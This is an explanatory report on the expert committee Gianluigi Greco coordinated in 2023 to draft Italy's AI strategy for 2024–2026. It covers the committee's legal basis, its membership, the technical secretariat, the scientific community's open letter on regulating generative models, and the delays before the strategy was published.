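# Gianluigi Greco and the expert committee for Italy's AI strategy, appointed in 2023

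## Why and how the government created the committee

In autumn 2023, the Italian government appointed Gianluigi Greco, a computer scientist at the University of Calabria, to coordinate a committee of experts that would help rewrite Italy's national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). He was then president of the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence (AIxIA), the field's scientific society. He has since become rector of his university and coordinates a second committee with a similar task, according to *Governo*, a June 2026 report by the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor.

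The committee appointed in 2023 is officially called the *Comitato di coordinamento*, or Coordination Committee. A politician in the Prime Minister's office set it up under a general power to form study groups, so it could advise him but not make decisions. Its work led to the Italian Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2024–2026, which the government published online in full on 22 July 2024.

### The offices involved

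Italy has no ministry for digital affairs. The Prime Minister's office handles them, with civil servants from its Department for Digital Transformation (the Department). Undersecretary Alessio Butti (the Undersecretary), a member of Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's party, Fratelli d'Italia, has political charge of digital affairs. He exercises powers that Meloni has delegated to him.

The Agenzia per l'Italia Digitale (AgID), a public agency created in 2012, carries out the government's digital agenda, mainly in the public administration. It works under the direction of the Prime Minister's office. Butti signed the appointment of AgID's director general, Mario Nobile, in March 2023.

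Ministries coordinate their digital policies in the Interministerial Committee for the Digital Transition (CITD). Mario Draghi's government created it in March 2021 and assigned it AI, along with broadband, electronic health records and blockchain. Butti holds the Prime Minister's powers over the CITD and chaired its meeting of 9 July 2025 (Comitato interministeriale per la transizione digitale, 2025). He also holds those powers over the Department and the agency, and all three bodies had a part in what followed.

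### The strategies already in place

The first of two earlier texts was a set of proposals from experts at the economic development ministry, usually dated to 2019. In *Politiche dell'intelligenza artificiale*, a political sociology study from Sapienza University of Rome, d'Albergo and Giovanelli (2025) attribute this first strategy to Giuseppe Conte's first government, which left office in September 2019. The preface to AgID's *Strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale 2024-2026* dates the proposals to 2020. The difference would be explained if the proposals were drafted in 2019 and finalised in 2020.

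Little came of it. Conte's second government fell, and Draghi took over in February 2021. He moved AI policy from the economic development ministry, which had handled it in practice, to Vittorio Colao, a former head of Vodafone who became minister for technological innovation. Colao had no ministry of his own and worked from the Prime Minister's office, where AI policy has remained since.

Draghi's ministers issued the second text, Governo Italiano's *Programma strategico Intelligenza Artificiale 2022-2024* (2021), on 24 November 2021. The research and economic development ministries and Colao's department prepared it with the help of nine experts. The programme had six objectives, eleven priority sectors and 24 policies under the headings of talent, research and applications. Many of the policies were quite specific, such as research chairs, more places on the national AI doctorate and an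 open collection of Italian-language data for training AI systems.

Most of the money was to come from Italy's post-pandemic recovery plan, which the European Union finances. The government indicated a possible source of funds for 16 policies. By d'Albergo and Giovanelli's count, 14 of these relied on the recovery plan, 11 of them entirely. They also report some success. New doctoral grants in AI rose from 156 in 2022 to 342 in 2023, and the government founded FAIR, a large research partnership between public institutes, universities and companies. The measures to attract researchers from abroad did not work.

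### Why the government wanted a new text

The programme was not an obvious failure when the Meloni government decided to revise it, but d'Albergo and Giovanelli give several reasons why it had lost influence. It served mainly to spend recovery funds on digital projects and was never a general plan for governing AI. Its projects were short-term, and Draghi's ministers had not arranged to evaluate or update it afterwards. Then, within a few weeks of each other in autumn 2022, Meloni took office and OpenAI released ChatGPT, which put generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) at the centre of a debate that the programme's drafters had not foreseen in 2021.

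The same study mentions the programme's approaching expiry as the occasion for the new government to acquire a strategy of its own. This is only part of the explanation, because the decision to revise the programme came in July 2023, eighteen months before it was due to end. The arrival of generative AI and the change of government fit the timing better. The study refers to a "necessity/opportunity" and places the new strategy within a wider effort by the Meloni government to build an "Italian way" to AI, with more national control over investment and rules.

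In *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2023), the press release that introduced the committee, AgID instead emphasized the rapid rise of AI and Italy's coming 2024 presidency of the G7, the group of large advanced democracies. The government wanted a leading role on AI by then, and AgID promised a strategy for the start of that year.

In the Conferenza delle Regioni e delle Province autonome's *Posizionamento sull'intelligenza artificiale delle Regioni e Province autonome* (2023), Italy's regional governments recalled that they had supported a revision of the strategy in the interministerial committee so that Italy could keep pace with other countries' large investments. Their support suggests that the governing parties' desire to put their name on a strategy was not the only reason for a new one.

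The European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, on 14 June 2023, three weeks before the decision to revise the Italian programme. AgID noted the date of the vote in a separate act, but did not include the vote among the reasons when it presented the committee.

### From the delegation to the decree

The legal process began a year earlier, when Meloni signed a decree on 25 November 2022 delegating to Butti her functions in technological innovation, the digital agenda, broadband and the digitalisation of the public administration. Italy's official journal, the Gazzetta Ufficiale (2022), published it on 6 December. The decree lists AI, between blockchain and augmented reality, among the emerging technologies for which he was to define the government's strategic direction and promote research, skills and governance. It also gave him her functions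 concerning AgID and the interministerial committee, and let him use the Department.

The most important clause for Greco's committee is in Article 2 of Butti's decree, which allows the Undersecretary to form study and advisory commissions and working groups on the matters the decree covers. On the same day, Meloni gave the same power to Alberto Barachini, the undersecretary for publishing, and Alessandro Morelli, the undersecretary for economic planning. Morelli's version also expressly allows him to appoint experts and consultants, which Butti's does not, but a power to form an advisory commission presumably includes choosing its members.

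On 6 July 2023 the interministerial committee met and decided to revise the Strategic Programme. The evidence is a recital, one of the opening paragraphs that set out the legal and factual grounds for an Italian official act. Nobile included it in AgID's *Determinazione direttoriale* of 7 November 2023, and the Prime Minister's office repeated it almost word for word in 2026. Neither version gives the reasons for the revision or its scope. The regions' paper offers some independent support by confirming that the subject came up in the committee.

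Three months later, on 13 October 2023, came the decree that created the committee. Its content is public only at second hand, through later acts that cite it. From AgID's act it emerges that the decree:

- established the Coordination Committee for the purpose of updating strategies on the use of AI, in direct support of the Undersecretary;
- placed a technical secretariat at AgID to assist both the committee and the Undersecretary (Article 6);
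- ruled out new costs to the public purse from work in the secretariat (Article 8).

These citations do not show whether the decree also named the members, set the committee a deadline or regulated its meetings. The decree behind the 2026 committee covers all of these in detail, but it is a separate act that applies a 2025 law, so its clauses are not evidence of the 2023 decree's wording.

AgID's act cites the October decree as a decree of the President of the Council of Ministers, the formal title of Italy's Prime Minister, while AgID's press release calls it the "Decree of the Undersecretary". Both descriptions can be right, because an undersecretary who exercises delegated powers acts in the Prime Minister's place, and a decree he signs takes the form of a prime-ministerial decree. Nobile's own appointment worked this way: AgID cites it as a prime-ministerial decree "a firma del" (bearing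 the signature of) Butti. On the 2026 decree, the signature block of the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri has "p.", short for *per* ("for"), before the Prime Minister's title, with Butti's name below. Butti very likely signed the October 2023 decree in the same way, so the committee was politically his initiative, though he acted with the Prime Minister's authority.

This report dates the committee's creation to 13 October 2023, the date that AgID's act and the 2026 decree give when they formally cite the founding decree. In a paper of 20 December 2023, the Conferenza delle Regioni e delle Province autonome welcomed the committee's creation "lo scorso 23 ottobre" (last 23 October), but no known step in the procedure falls on that day. The regions may have mistyped a digit or meant the day they heard the news; their paper gives no explanation. D'Albergo and Giovanelli put the committee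 in November 2023, which fits the start of its public life.

Certain government acts, including this decree, can take effect only after the Corte dei conti, Italy's Court of Auditors, has checked their legality and registered them. The court registered the decree on 3 November 2023 under number 3907, according to the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri. This step took three weeks, compared with four days for the delegation of 2022.

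On the day the decree was registered, Butti sent AgID the names for the technical secretariat. On 7 November Nobile signed the act that organised the secretariat. On 9 November Butti presented the committee, with Greco as its coordinator, at the foreign press association in Rome, and AgID announced that the committee was entering its operational phase. This public launch came less than a week after the decree was registered, although Butti had taken more than three months to get from the interministerial decision to a decree. It also came a week after the AI Safety Summit in Britain, where 28 governments, including Italy's, had signed a declaration on the safe development of AI.

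### What the committee had to do

According to the AgID press release, the committee's purpose is to analyse the impact of AI and work out the Italian strategic plan. Elsewhere the release describes a smaller role, in which the members "will contribute" to drafting the national strategy and the committee supports the government, to which the strategy belongs. The smaller role matches the legal basis. The Undersecretary's power was to form bodies for study and advice, the committee worked in direct support of him, and under AgID's act the final document summarising its work was to go to him. None of these texts gives the committee authority to adopt a strategy, spend money or bind a ministry.

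By the time the strategy came out, AgID was describing the committee's task more broadly. In its July 2024 press release, it wrote that the experts had drafted the text to support the government in defining national legislation on AI as well as strategies. The purpose stated in AgID's act of November 2023 did not include legislation, although in a press release that month AgID did refer in general terms to the committee's importance for the regulation of AI. The government had meanwhile sent an AI bill to parliament, which may explain the later wording.

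The sources also describe the committee's purpose differently. In November 2023 AgID defined it as the *aggiornamento* (updating) of strategies on the use of AI, but in 2026 the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri wrote *individuazione* (identification). "Updating" suggests revising the existing programme, as the interministerial committee had decided in July, while "identification" suggests a fresh start. AgID's wording is more likely to reflect the original, because Nobile wrote within four weeks of the decree and the press release uses the same term in its title. But the 2026 text comes from the office that issued the decree, so the question remains open without the decree itself.

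Whether the committee was to update the existing strategy or write a new one matters little in law, since its role was advisory either way. Italian officials also use "updating" loosely. In 2021, Draghi's ministers called for a "radicale aggiornamento" ("radical update") of the national strategy and then published an entirely new programme. The 2023 committee likewise produced a document with its own title, period and structure, which d'Albergo and Giovanelli count as Italy's third national strategy.

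## Choosing Greco and the other members

### Greco's position in 2023

Greco was director of the University of Calabria's Department of Mathematics and Computer Science and president of AIxIA when Butti presented the committee in November. He had already listed both posts in his slides *Digitalizzazione (e Intelligenza Artificiale) in Calabria* (Greco, 2023), three months before the decree that created the committee.

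Greco had become a full professor in November 2017 and head of the department in 2018. His predecessor as head, Nicola Leone, belonged to the same AI research group and later became the university's rector. AIxIA, which Greco had led since January 2022, dates from 1988 and has more than 1,500 professors and researchers, according to his SFSCON conference speaker profile, *Gianluigi Greco*.

Much of his research is theoretical. Prima Pagina News' *Unical, alla guida del Dipartimento di Matematica e Informatica rimane Gianluigi Greco* (2024) lists four fields: the logical foundations of intelligent systems, formal models of agents that compete or cooperate, constraint satisfaction, and techniques for reasoning and machine learning. Constraint satisfaction means finding values that meet many conditions at once, as in a school timetable without clashes. No known method solves all such problems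 quickly, so Greco looked for "islands of tractability", families of problems whose structure allows a fast solution. This work is not closely related to the large language models behind ChatGPT, but it had earned him a solid reputation among AI researchers. He had over 200 publications, a fellowship of the European AI association (2020) and a distinguished paper award (2018) from IJCAI, one of the field's main conferences. He was also an associate editor of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

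He also had some experience of public administration and business. He took part in a working group at AGENAS, the agency for regional health services, on a national AI platform for primary care. By May 2024 he sat on the ethics committee of a finance ministry project to develop tools for tax judges. He co-founded two companies, Artémat in 2005 and IDUM, a university spin-off, in 2011.

Greco later became rector of the University of Calabria, for a term that runs from 2025 to 2031 (EUPeace, *Gianluigi Greco is the new Rector of the University of Calabria*). In November 2025 the conference of Italian rectors put him in charge of its group on digital strategies (Prima Pagina News, *Crui & Intelligenza Artificiale. I rettori italiani scelgono Gianluigi Greco*, 2025).

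### What officials and Greco said about the choice

AgID's only stated reason for choosing the committee's members was their "comprovata competenza ed esperienza" (proven competence and experience), and it gave no separate reason for making Greco the coordinator. The government published no selection procedure. Neither AgID's press releases nor the later acts that cite the founding decree mention a call for candidates, a shortlist or criteria. At least one step is documented for the 2026 committee. Butti asked the Prime Minister in February 2026 to indicate experts, according to the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri (2026).

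The most likely explanation for Greco's selection is his presidency of AIxIA. AgID mentioned it alongside his professorship when introducing him, and the role gave the government a coordinator with a link to most of the country's AI researchers. Six months later, Prima Pagina News offered another explanation, writing that a CV like his could not go unnoticed at Palazzo Chigi, the Prime Minister's seat. But the article is a tribute to a local success and cites nobody in the government.

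Greco's own view of the task is hard to find. AgID's release of 9 November 2023 contains no quotations from him or anyone else. On 31 January 2024, while the expert committee was at work, he appeared before the Chamber of Deputies' committee on productive activities, which heard 82 individuals and organisations over 17 sittings for its inquiry into AI and Italian industry. The deputies did not report his evidence separately in their conclusions. Paolo Benanti, another member of the expert committee, appeared three weeks later. The Camera dei deputati's *Indagine conoscitiva sull’intelligenza artificiale* (2024) lists Greco only as president of AIxIA and Benanti as a lecturer in the ethics of technology, and neither as a representative of the expert committee.

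Greco commented on the finished strategy in AgID's *Pubblicato il documento completo della Strategia Italiana per l’Intelligenza Artificiale 2024-2026* (2024), describing AI as a concrete engine of development for Italy and endorsing transparent, reliable systems "in sintonia con i nostri valori" (in tune with our values). His comments are close to the government's language and give little indication of how he understood the job at the outset.

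### The thirteen members

AgID named thirteen people on 9 November 2023. It listed a position for nearly all of them but not always a field, so some of the fields below come from other biographical sources. For example, the Government of Canada's *Canada-Italy Joint Advisory Group on Artificial Intelligence* gives the field of Maria Chiara Carrozza, then president of the National Research Council (CNR), Italy's largest public research body.

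| Member | Affiliation in November 2023 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Gianluigi Greco (coordinator) | University of Calabria; AIxIA | Computer science |
| Viviana Acquaviva | City University of New York | Astrophysics |
| Paolo Benanti | Pontifical Gregorian University; adviser to Pope Francis on AI | Theology and ethics of technology |
| Guido Boella | University of Turin (deputy rector) | Computer science |
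| Marco Camisani Calzolari | None given | Science communication |
| Virginio Cantoni | University of Pavia (emeritus) | Computer engineering |
| Maria Chiara Carrozza | CNR (president) | Bioengineering and biorobotics |
| Rita Cucchiara | University of Modena and Reggio Emilia | Computer vision |
| Agostino La Bella | University of Rome Tor Vergata | Management engineering |
| Silvestro Micera | École polytechnique fédérale de Lausanne | Neural engineering |
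| Giuliano Noci | Politecnico di Milano | Strategy and marketing |
| Edoardo Carlo Raffiotta | University of Milano-Bicocca; practising lawyer | Constitutional law |
| Ranieri Razzante | Universities of Bologna and Naples Suor Orsola Benincasa | Anti-money-laundering and cybersecurity rules |

Only four of the thirteen members (Greco, Boella, Cantoni and Cucchiara) worked in computer science or computer engineering. Two bioengineers, Carrozza and Micera, bring the technical group to six. Acquaviva is a natural scientist, and the other six members covered law (two), management (two), ethics (one) and communication (one). La Bella could be counted as an engineer instead, which would give the technical disciplines seven of the thirteen members.

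Two members, Acquaviva and Micera, worked abroad. Three were women, or 23 per cent, roughly in line with the share in the field. In its 2021 programme, the Italian government had cited a survey in which 19.6 per cent of researchers were women, and had listed the gender gap among the weaknesses of Italian AI research.

AgID did not present any member as representing a ministry, company, trade union or civil-society group. Some members had links outside academia, such as Raffiotta's legal practice and Greco's start-ups, but they served as experts. Camisani Calzolari was the only member AgID introduced without mentioning a university or research post.

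The committee later gained a fourteenth member, Antonio Teti, who teaches and writes on cybersecurity and intelligence. AgID included him in its list of 22 July 2024 but did not say when or why he had joined. He must have joined after the presentation of 9 November 2023, unless AgID's first list was incomplete. No published decree or announcement narrows the date further. His field suggests that Butti wanted more expertise in security, but this is a guess, since Razzante already had some expertise in that area.

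### A spoils system?

In the fullest published assessment of the membership, d'Albergo and Giovanelli compare the committee with the nine experts behind the 2021 programme. They describe the earlier group as drawn entirely from Italian public research, and the 2023 committee as an attempt at a "più eterogeneo e ibrido" (more heterogeneous and hybrid) group. As evidence, they cite Greco's AIxIA post, the two members abroad, the papal adviser Benanti, and Camisani Calzolari, a guest on programmes of the private broadcaster Mediaset. They add that earlier scholars had treated this way of choosing experts as an innovation.

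They criticize Butti for replacing all the previous experts, which they call "una prevedibile forma di spoil system" (a predictable form of spoils system). In a spoils system, a new government replaces its predecessor's appointees with its own.

Rita Cucchiara served in both groups, so the claim of complete replacement is wrong. The Italian government thanked her by name in the 2021 programme, and she was on AgID's list two years later. Butti therefore left out eight of the nine earlier members. That is still very high turnover, and with thirteen places to fill, he could have kept more of them without giving up the new disciplines.

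Even so, "spoils system" may be too strong. The 2021 experts belonged to a working group whose task, as Ancitel's *Intelligenza Artificiale, nasce il Gruppo di Lavoro sulla Strategia Nazionale* (2021) reported, was to update the strategy for the ministers. The group had delivered the programme before Meloni took office, and Butti did not remove its members from permanent posts. D'Albergo and Giovanelli do not claim that the new members were less qualified or that Butti chose them for party loyalty. At least one appointment suggests he did not, since Carrozza had been education minister in Enrico Letta's centre-left government in 2013–2014. The turnover is consistent with a government that wanted its own advisers, but without a published procedure it is impossible to tell how much politics influenced individual choices.

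The case for a broader panel is fairly good. The 2021 programme leaned towards talent and research, as one might expect from nine researchers. The 2024–2026 strategy also has chapters on companies and public administration, where expertise in law and management is useful. Generative AI had since raised questions, for instance about work and public information, that computer scientists have no special authority to settle.

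The broader committee had less technical depth, though. According to the affiliations that Ancitel published, six of the nine experts in 2021 were computer scientists or computer engineers, compared with four of the thirteen in 2023. The 2021 group also had a majority of women, with five. D'Albergo and Giovanelli are right that the 2023 committee was more mixed than its predecessor, but the new variety was mostly in academic disciplines. Twelve of the thirteen members still came from universities or research bodies. They included professors of management and experts on regulation, but nobody represented companies or the people whom AI systems affect.

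### The appeal on generative models

Soon after the committee's launch, the association Greco led publicly disagreed with the government he was advising. The disagreement concerned the EU's AI Act, then in its final negotiations, and particularly foundation models. These are large models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that other companies adapt for their own products.

The Italian government wanted light rules for foundation models. On 19 November 2023 Euractiv (2023) reported on a "non-paper", an informal negotiating document, in which France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct with no sanctions at first. The three governments opposed statutory regulation of the models and did not want to introduce untested norms, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). They called their alternative "mandatory self-regulation". They reasoned that the risks lie in how people apply AI systems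 and not in the technology itself, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*.

A week later, on 26 November, AIxIA and eight other scientific bodies headed the list of signatories to an open letter, *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi*. The letter asked the Italian government to support clear rules for generative models in the final AI Act. It listed known defects, including opaque training data, bias, unpredictable errors and the ease of using the models for disinformation.

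Companies outside Europe make most of these models. The signatories mainly argued that without rules for the developers, small European firms that build products on the models would carry the whole burden of complying with the AI Act, even though they do not control the models. Such rules would shift part of the responsibility to the developers and oblige them to be transparent with their customers. The signatories considered voluntary codes of conduct insufficient because nobody can enforce them.

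They did not mention the joint paper, and they politely asked the government to "continue" working for clear rules. But the request was incompatible with the position Italy had just taken with France and Germany. AI experts sent a similar letter to the German government on 28 November, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog that dismissed the three governments' plan as "regulation-washing".

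Greco did not sign the letter individually, although two organisations in which he held office, AIxIA and the Italian Society for the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (SIpEIA), signed as bodies. He may have considered AIxIA's signature enough, though its two vice-presidents, Davide Bacciu and Chiara Ghidini, added their own names. So did Nicu Sebe, president of the computer vision society that also signed, and at least four professors from Greco's university. Greco may have held back because of his new role as a government adviser, but he gave no reason in the letter or in AgID's releases.

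The appeal is therefore good evidence that AIxIA stayed independent when its president took the job, but weaker evidence that Greco himself did. He did not prevent the association from signing, but how its leadership decided to sign is not public.

Cucchiara's case is clearer because she signed under her own name, the only one of the thirteen committee members to do so. Three of her colleagues from the 2021 group, Fosca Giannotti, Marco Conti and Michela Milano, also signed. If Butti had kept more of that group, the committee would probably have had more open critics of the government's position. There is no sign that he punished Greco or Cucchiara for their dissent, and both were still on the committee when AgID published the strategy in July 2024. By then the EU had adopted the AI Act with binding obligations for developers of general-purpose models, much as the signatories had wanted.

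## How the committee worked and what AgID did

Greco coordinated the committee, but the only detailed public rules concern the technical secretariat that served it. Nobile's act no. 261 of 7 November 2023 specified the secretariat's members and their tasks, but not how the thirteen committee members were to debate, vote or approve a text.

### A secretariat larger than the committee

The secretariat had nineteen members, six more than the committee. Butti and the Department chose fifteen of them, including the coordinator, Simone Guanziroli. The other four came from AgID. AgID's list gives the fifteen experts' professional titles (two lawyers, two engineers and eleven other graduates) but not their employers or fields. It also doesn't separate Butti's own experts from the Department's representatives, so you can't tell from it how many were civil servants and how many came from companies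 or universities.

Nobile could add, remove or replace members of the secretariat by his own decision. This formally gave AgID control over the staff, but there is no sign that he used the power, and he did not choose the original members. Butti's letter of 3 November seems to have named even AgID's four representatives, who made up about a fifth of the secretariat. AgID hosted the secretariat, but Butti decided most of its membership.

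### Who held the pen

The secretariat handled the committee's correspondence, took the minutes and kept the archive. It was also to link the committee's members with any working groups the committee set up and any outsiders it formally asked for help. Greco and Guanziroli could each convene the secretariat, and Guanziroli could limit how many of its members attended committee meetings.

Other tasks gave the secretariat more influence. Its members were to take an active part in the committee's meetings and could propose their own initiatives and solutions. They prepared all the documents the committee needed and wrote summary notes for Butti. Nothing in the act required Greco to approve these notes first, so Butti had his own source of information about the discussions. The secretariat was also to write the document summarising the committee's work and submit it to Butti by 31 January 2024.

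Under these rules the secretariat was responsible for drafting the strategy, but official accounts credit the committee with the finished document. In its July 2024 release, AgID credited the secretariat only with supporting the organisation and drafting. Nobile, in the magazine Ecoscienza (2024), and the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri, in 2026, also described the strategy as the work of an expert committee. However, the strategy's cover carries AgID's name.

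These accounts are compatible if the members supplied the ideas and perhaps draft passages, and the secretariat turned them into a single document. That would have suited thirteen specialists who mostly had full-time posts elsewhere. The "final document" may also have been a report to Butti that somebody later reworked into the strategy. Without drafts or minutes, outsiders cannot tell who wrote which chapter or how much Butti's experts changed.

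### Unpaid and confidential work

Members of the secretariat received no pay, attendance fees or expenses. Public employees took part as one of their official duties, and everyone else worked for free. Their own employer or organisation paid for any travel.

They also had to sign a pledge not to disclose any material or information they came across in the work. They could share confidential papers, among themselves or with outsiders, only through secure tools to be chosen at the committee's first meeting. The act barred them from sending such papers by email or through any messaging service or social network that the committee had not approved as secure.

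All these terms apply to the secretariat. The thirteen committee members probably worked under similar ones, but the act does not cover their pay or require them to sign anything. The email restrictions affected them indirectly by limiting how the secretariat could send them papers.

There were good reasons for some confidentiality. The group was discussing policies the government had not yet adopted, while Italy was negotiating the AI Act and preparing its own law. Experts can criticise a politician's idea or change their minds more freely if their remarks will not appear in the press. The restrictions on email also made leaks less likely.

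As a result, the public cannot see which proposals the committee rejected, whether Butti asked for changes, or whose arguments prevailed. This matters more because the secretariat included unpaid outsiders, who would normally have another source of income, and some may have had a commercial interest in AI policy. Nobile's act cites the general law on incompatible public appointments as one of its legal grounds, but none of the act's seven articles requires members to declare their interests. The act, which sets the rules for the work, is published in the transparency section of AgID's website, but the records of the work are not public.

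### What is known of the meetings

It is not public how often the committee met, whom it heard or whether it formed working groups. AgID says only that the experts "worked intensively". In December 2023 the Conferenza delle Regioni e delle Province autonome (2023) asked for the regions to contribute to the secretariat's work straight away, but there is no record of a reply or a regional contribution.

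The Chamber of Deputies' inquiry into AI, at which Greco and Benanti gave evidence, left a much fuller record than the committee did. Its hearings ran from 19 September 2023 to 21 February 2024, overlapping with the committee's work. The Chamber counted 88 speakers and attached 43 written contributions to the verbatim record. The comparison is a little unfair, because parliamentary committees, unlike a politician's advisers, are meant to take evidence in public. Many of the same questions came up in both places, but only the deputies' discussions are public.

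The best account by a member is Benanti's, in a spring 2024 interview with Fortune Italia, *La fabbrica (AI) di San Pietro*. By then he also chaired a separate government committee on AI and publishing, which Undersecretary Barachini had set up. Benanti called such work "prepolitico" (pre-political) and said both committees had analysed what was happening, judged it with scientific expertise and left the decisions to politicians. That matches the legal role of Greco's committee, which was advisory. But Benanti took his examples, such as watermarks for machine-made content, from the publishing committee, so the interview reveals little about how Greco ran the other one. Greco has left no comparable account, and his known comments concern the finished text.

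### From the January deadline to July

The committee had twelve weeks, including the Christmas holidays, between its presentation on 9 November and its deadline of 31 January. This was short for a national strategy, though it matched AgID's public promise. Nobile had left room for delay by allowing the secretariat to continue for as long as the committee was active.

The date Butti received the final text is not public. On 12 March, six weeks after the deadline, he told a conference in Rome that the government, and his Department in particular, were preparing the national strategy. His speech, *Intervento di apertura* (2024), did not mention the committee. The committee may have been running late, but more probably the Department was already working on a text from the experts. Butti spoke of creating a foundation to carry out the strategy, which became one of the document's main proposals,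 although he could have suggested the idea to the committee himself. By late April, Benanti was talking about the committee's report as finished. The committee therefore most likely delivered the text between late January and early March, and almost certainly before the end of April.

An executive summary appeared first, and the University of Bologna has a copy filed under 1 April 2024. Within days of its release, *Italy's AI Strategy for 2024-2026*, an article by Lusardi and Faranda on the law firm DLA Piper's blog, attributed the summary to AgID and the Department. Lusardi and Faranda were still waiting for the government's AI bill, which the cabinet approved on 23 April. The full strategy followed on 22 July, almost six months after the deadline.

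The AI Act may explain the gap. The Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri later wrote that the strategy "è stato aggiornato" (was updated) after the EU approved the regulation, but did not give a date or list the changes. The timing makes this plausible. EU negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 9 December 2023. In late January, parliamentary researchers expected the Council to approve it in February and the European Parliament by April (Senato della Repubblica e Camera dei deputati, *Conferenza sull'intelligenza artificiale*, 2024). So at the committee's deadline, the main content of the AI Act was known, but the EU had not yet adopted it. The European Parliament voted on 13 March, the regulation is dated 13 June, and AgID released the strategy a few days after the regulation appeared in the EU's official journal.

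Waiting for the final law made sense, but the strategy does not seem to have been revised much. The spring summary already included the strategy's four areas, the proposed foundation and a national repository of data and models. The full text also repeats the beginning of AgID's summary word for word. The strategy states that generative AI arrived "nell'ultimo anno" (in the last year), which fits late 2023 better than July 2024. In its chapter on the state of AI, every cited report with a year in its title is from 2023.

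The proposals on supervision are a more telling sign. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Italian strategy for artificial intelligence* reported that the experts recommended a new agency to oversee AI under the European rules. But the cabinet had already given this role to two existing bodies, AgID and the National Cybersecurity Agency, in its April bill. The committee may have kept its advice on purpose, but more likely nobody updated this part of the text.

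In July 2024 Butti said the text was already supporting the government's work on AI legislation. Fortune Italia reported that the bill was based on the work of both Greco's committee and the committee on publishing. In *Ora un campione italiano dell'intelligenza artificiale*, an October 2025 interview with Astorri, Butti said that much of the strategy committee's work went into the bill. He had an interest in saying so, and his memory of the period was imperfect. He placed the government's start, and with it the committee, before the final three-way EU negotiations on the AI Act, but those talks were almost over when he presented the committee's members.

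The bill was also late, because the ministries took several weeks longer to agree on its content than the government's announced deadline of Easter allowed. Butti may have preferred to hold back the experts' full advice while his colleagues negotiated, though neither he nor AgID has given this as a reason. The AI Act is a good reason for waiting until spring or early summer, but it does not explain why the government could publish a summary in about April and not the rest. By the time the full strategy came out, a Senate committee had begun its hearings on the bill.

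### The published strategy

The strategy is 38 pages long and groups its proposals under research, public administration, companies and training. For research, the experts proposed Italian language models and measures to attract and keep talented people. They proposed guidelines to help public bodies buy and develop AI, and a dedicated fund and local "facilitators" to help companies adopt it. The training proposals ranged from schools to courses for people already in work. A new foundation was to carry out and coordinate the strategy and monitor progress against targets in each area. The last chapter covers the regulatory context. The experts wanted AI systems designed for Italy's particular needs because they feared that imported ones would weaken the country's competitive strengths. They also listed the risks of the strategy itself, including cultural homogenisation, excessive national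 regulation and failure. D’Albergo and Giovanelli note that the earlier strategies had no such list, and see the list as part of the government's effort to bring AI policy under national control.

Greco's own description of the strategy has the same national emphasis. In the English version of its announcement, AgID (2024) quotes him as praising it for "enhancing our peculiarities". His wording is close to that of the strategy, which calls for technology in tune with Italian values and the country's "peculiarità".

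## Where the ministries stood, and what changed in 2026

The 2024–2026 strategy has chapters on research and on companies, the fields of the university and industry ministries, but neither ministry had a seat on the committee that produced it. The government set up the committee at the Department, according to AgID (2023), and it answered to Butti. Ministers could give their views in the interministerial committee.

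### Ministries and regions in 2023

The university ministry's position was weak even on the interministerial committee. The industry minister already had a regular seat there, but the university minister gained one only through Italy's AI law, Law 132/2025 (Parlamento italiano, *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132*, 2025). The university minister may have attended earlier meetings when research was on the agenda. In 2021, by contrast, the research and economic development ministries had prepared the national programme together with Colao's department.

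There is no public record of any ministry contributing to the 2024–2026 text. Officials may well have sent comments in the months between the committee's deadline and publication, when the Department had the draft.

The interministerial committee probably never approved the strategy. In its decree of 6 May 2026, the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri retraces the strategy's history, from the ministers' decision to revise the old programme to the publication of the new text in July 2024. It mentions no approval by the ministers, although it quotes in full the 2025 rule that now requires one. This omission is not proof, but the officials drafting the decree had every reason to cite an approval if there had been one.

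The regions also asked to contribute immediately to the technical secretariat's work. In a paper of December 2023, the Conferenza delle Regioni e delle Province autonome offered their early experience with AI and made twelve points. The most expensive was a request for national money that the regions would spend on preparing public data for AI systems. They complained that much of the data was of poor quality or still on paper, and that the recovery plan had no specific funds for this work. They also wanted urgent recruitment of IT specialists, since many small public bodies had none, and national AI models that administrations could share.

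Some of this resembles the published strategy, which proposes Italian language models and a national repository of data and models. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because the experts could easily have had the same ideas independently. The regions later had a joint project, Reg4IA, with trials in health, tourism, mobility and other fields. Ministers reviewed its progress in July 2025 (CITD, 2025).

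### The commission on AI and information

Like Butti, Alberto Barachini, the undersecretary for publishing, had a panel of AI experts. Barachini was a member of Forza Italia, another party in the coalition. The commission he had appointed, which the press nicknamed the "Commissione Algoritmi", advised the department for information and publishing. Barachini gave it two subjects, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Algoritmi*. One was copyright, where its observations might become the basis for legislation, and the other was the protection of original journalism and editorial responsibility.

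Its first head was Giuliano Amato, a former president of the Constitutional Court. Some commentators mocked the choice of an 85-year-old with little connection to new technology, but he left over a political dispute. He and Meloni were on bad terms because he had warned that Italian democracy might go the way of Hungary's and Poland's. At her end-of-year press conference, she remarked that his appointment had not been her initiative. Amato resigned in early January 2024 and told the newspaper Corriere della Sera that her criticism was the main reason.

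Paolo Benanti, who was already working on the strategy in Greco's committee, took over. In L'Indipendente, Walter Ferri argued that the two bodies shared their topics and aims and might get in each other's way, especially because Fratelli d'Italia and Forza Italia were competing before the 2024 European elections. He thought Benanti, with a role in both, might either bring the two groups into line, which would make one of them redundant, or pursue his own aims at their expense, like the servant of two masters in Goldoni's comedy.

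Barachini's description of the remit best answers this criticism. Copyright and journalism are a small part of AI policy, and Greco's committee had to cover research, companies, public administration and training. The undersecretaries also held separate delegations from Meloni, so neither could have taken over the other's subject. Where the subjects overlapped, for instance on labels for AI-generated content, having a member in common was an easy way to keep the advice consistent. No public disagreement between the two bodies is known, but one of them worked in confidence, so a disagreement might never have become public.

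Ferri's other objection is harder to answer. He pointed out that the government could ignore Barachini's experts, for example if it thought their advice would hold back economic growth. The government could also ignore Greco's committee.

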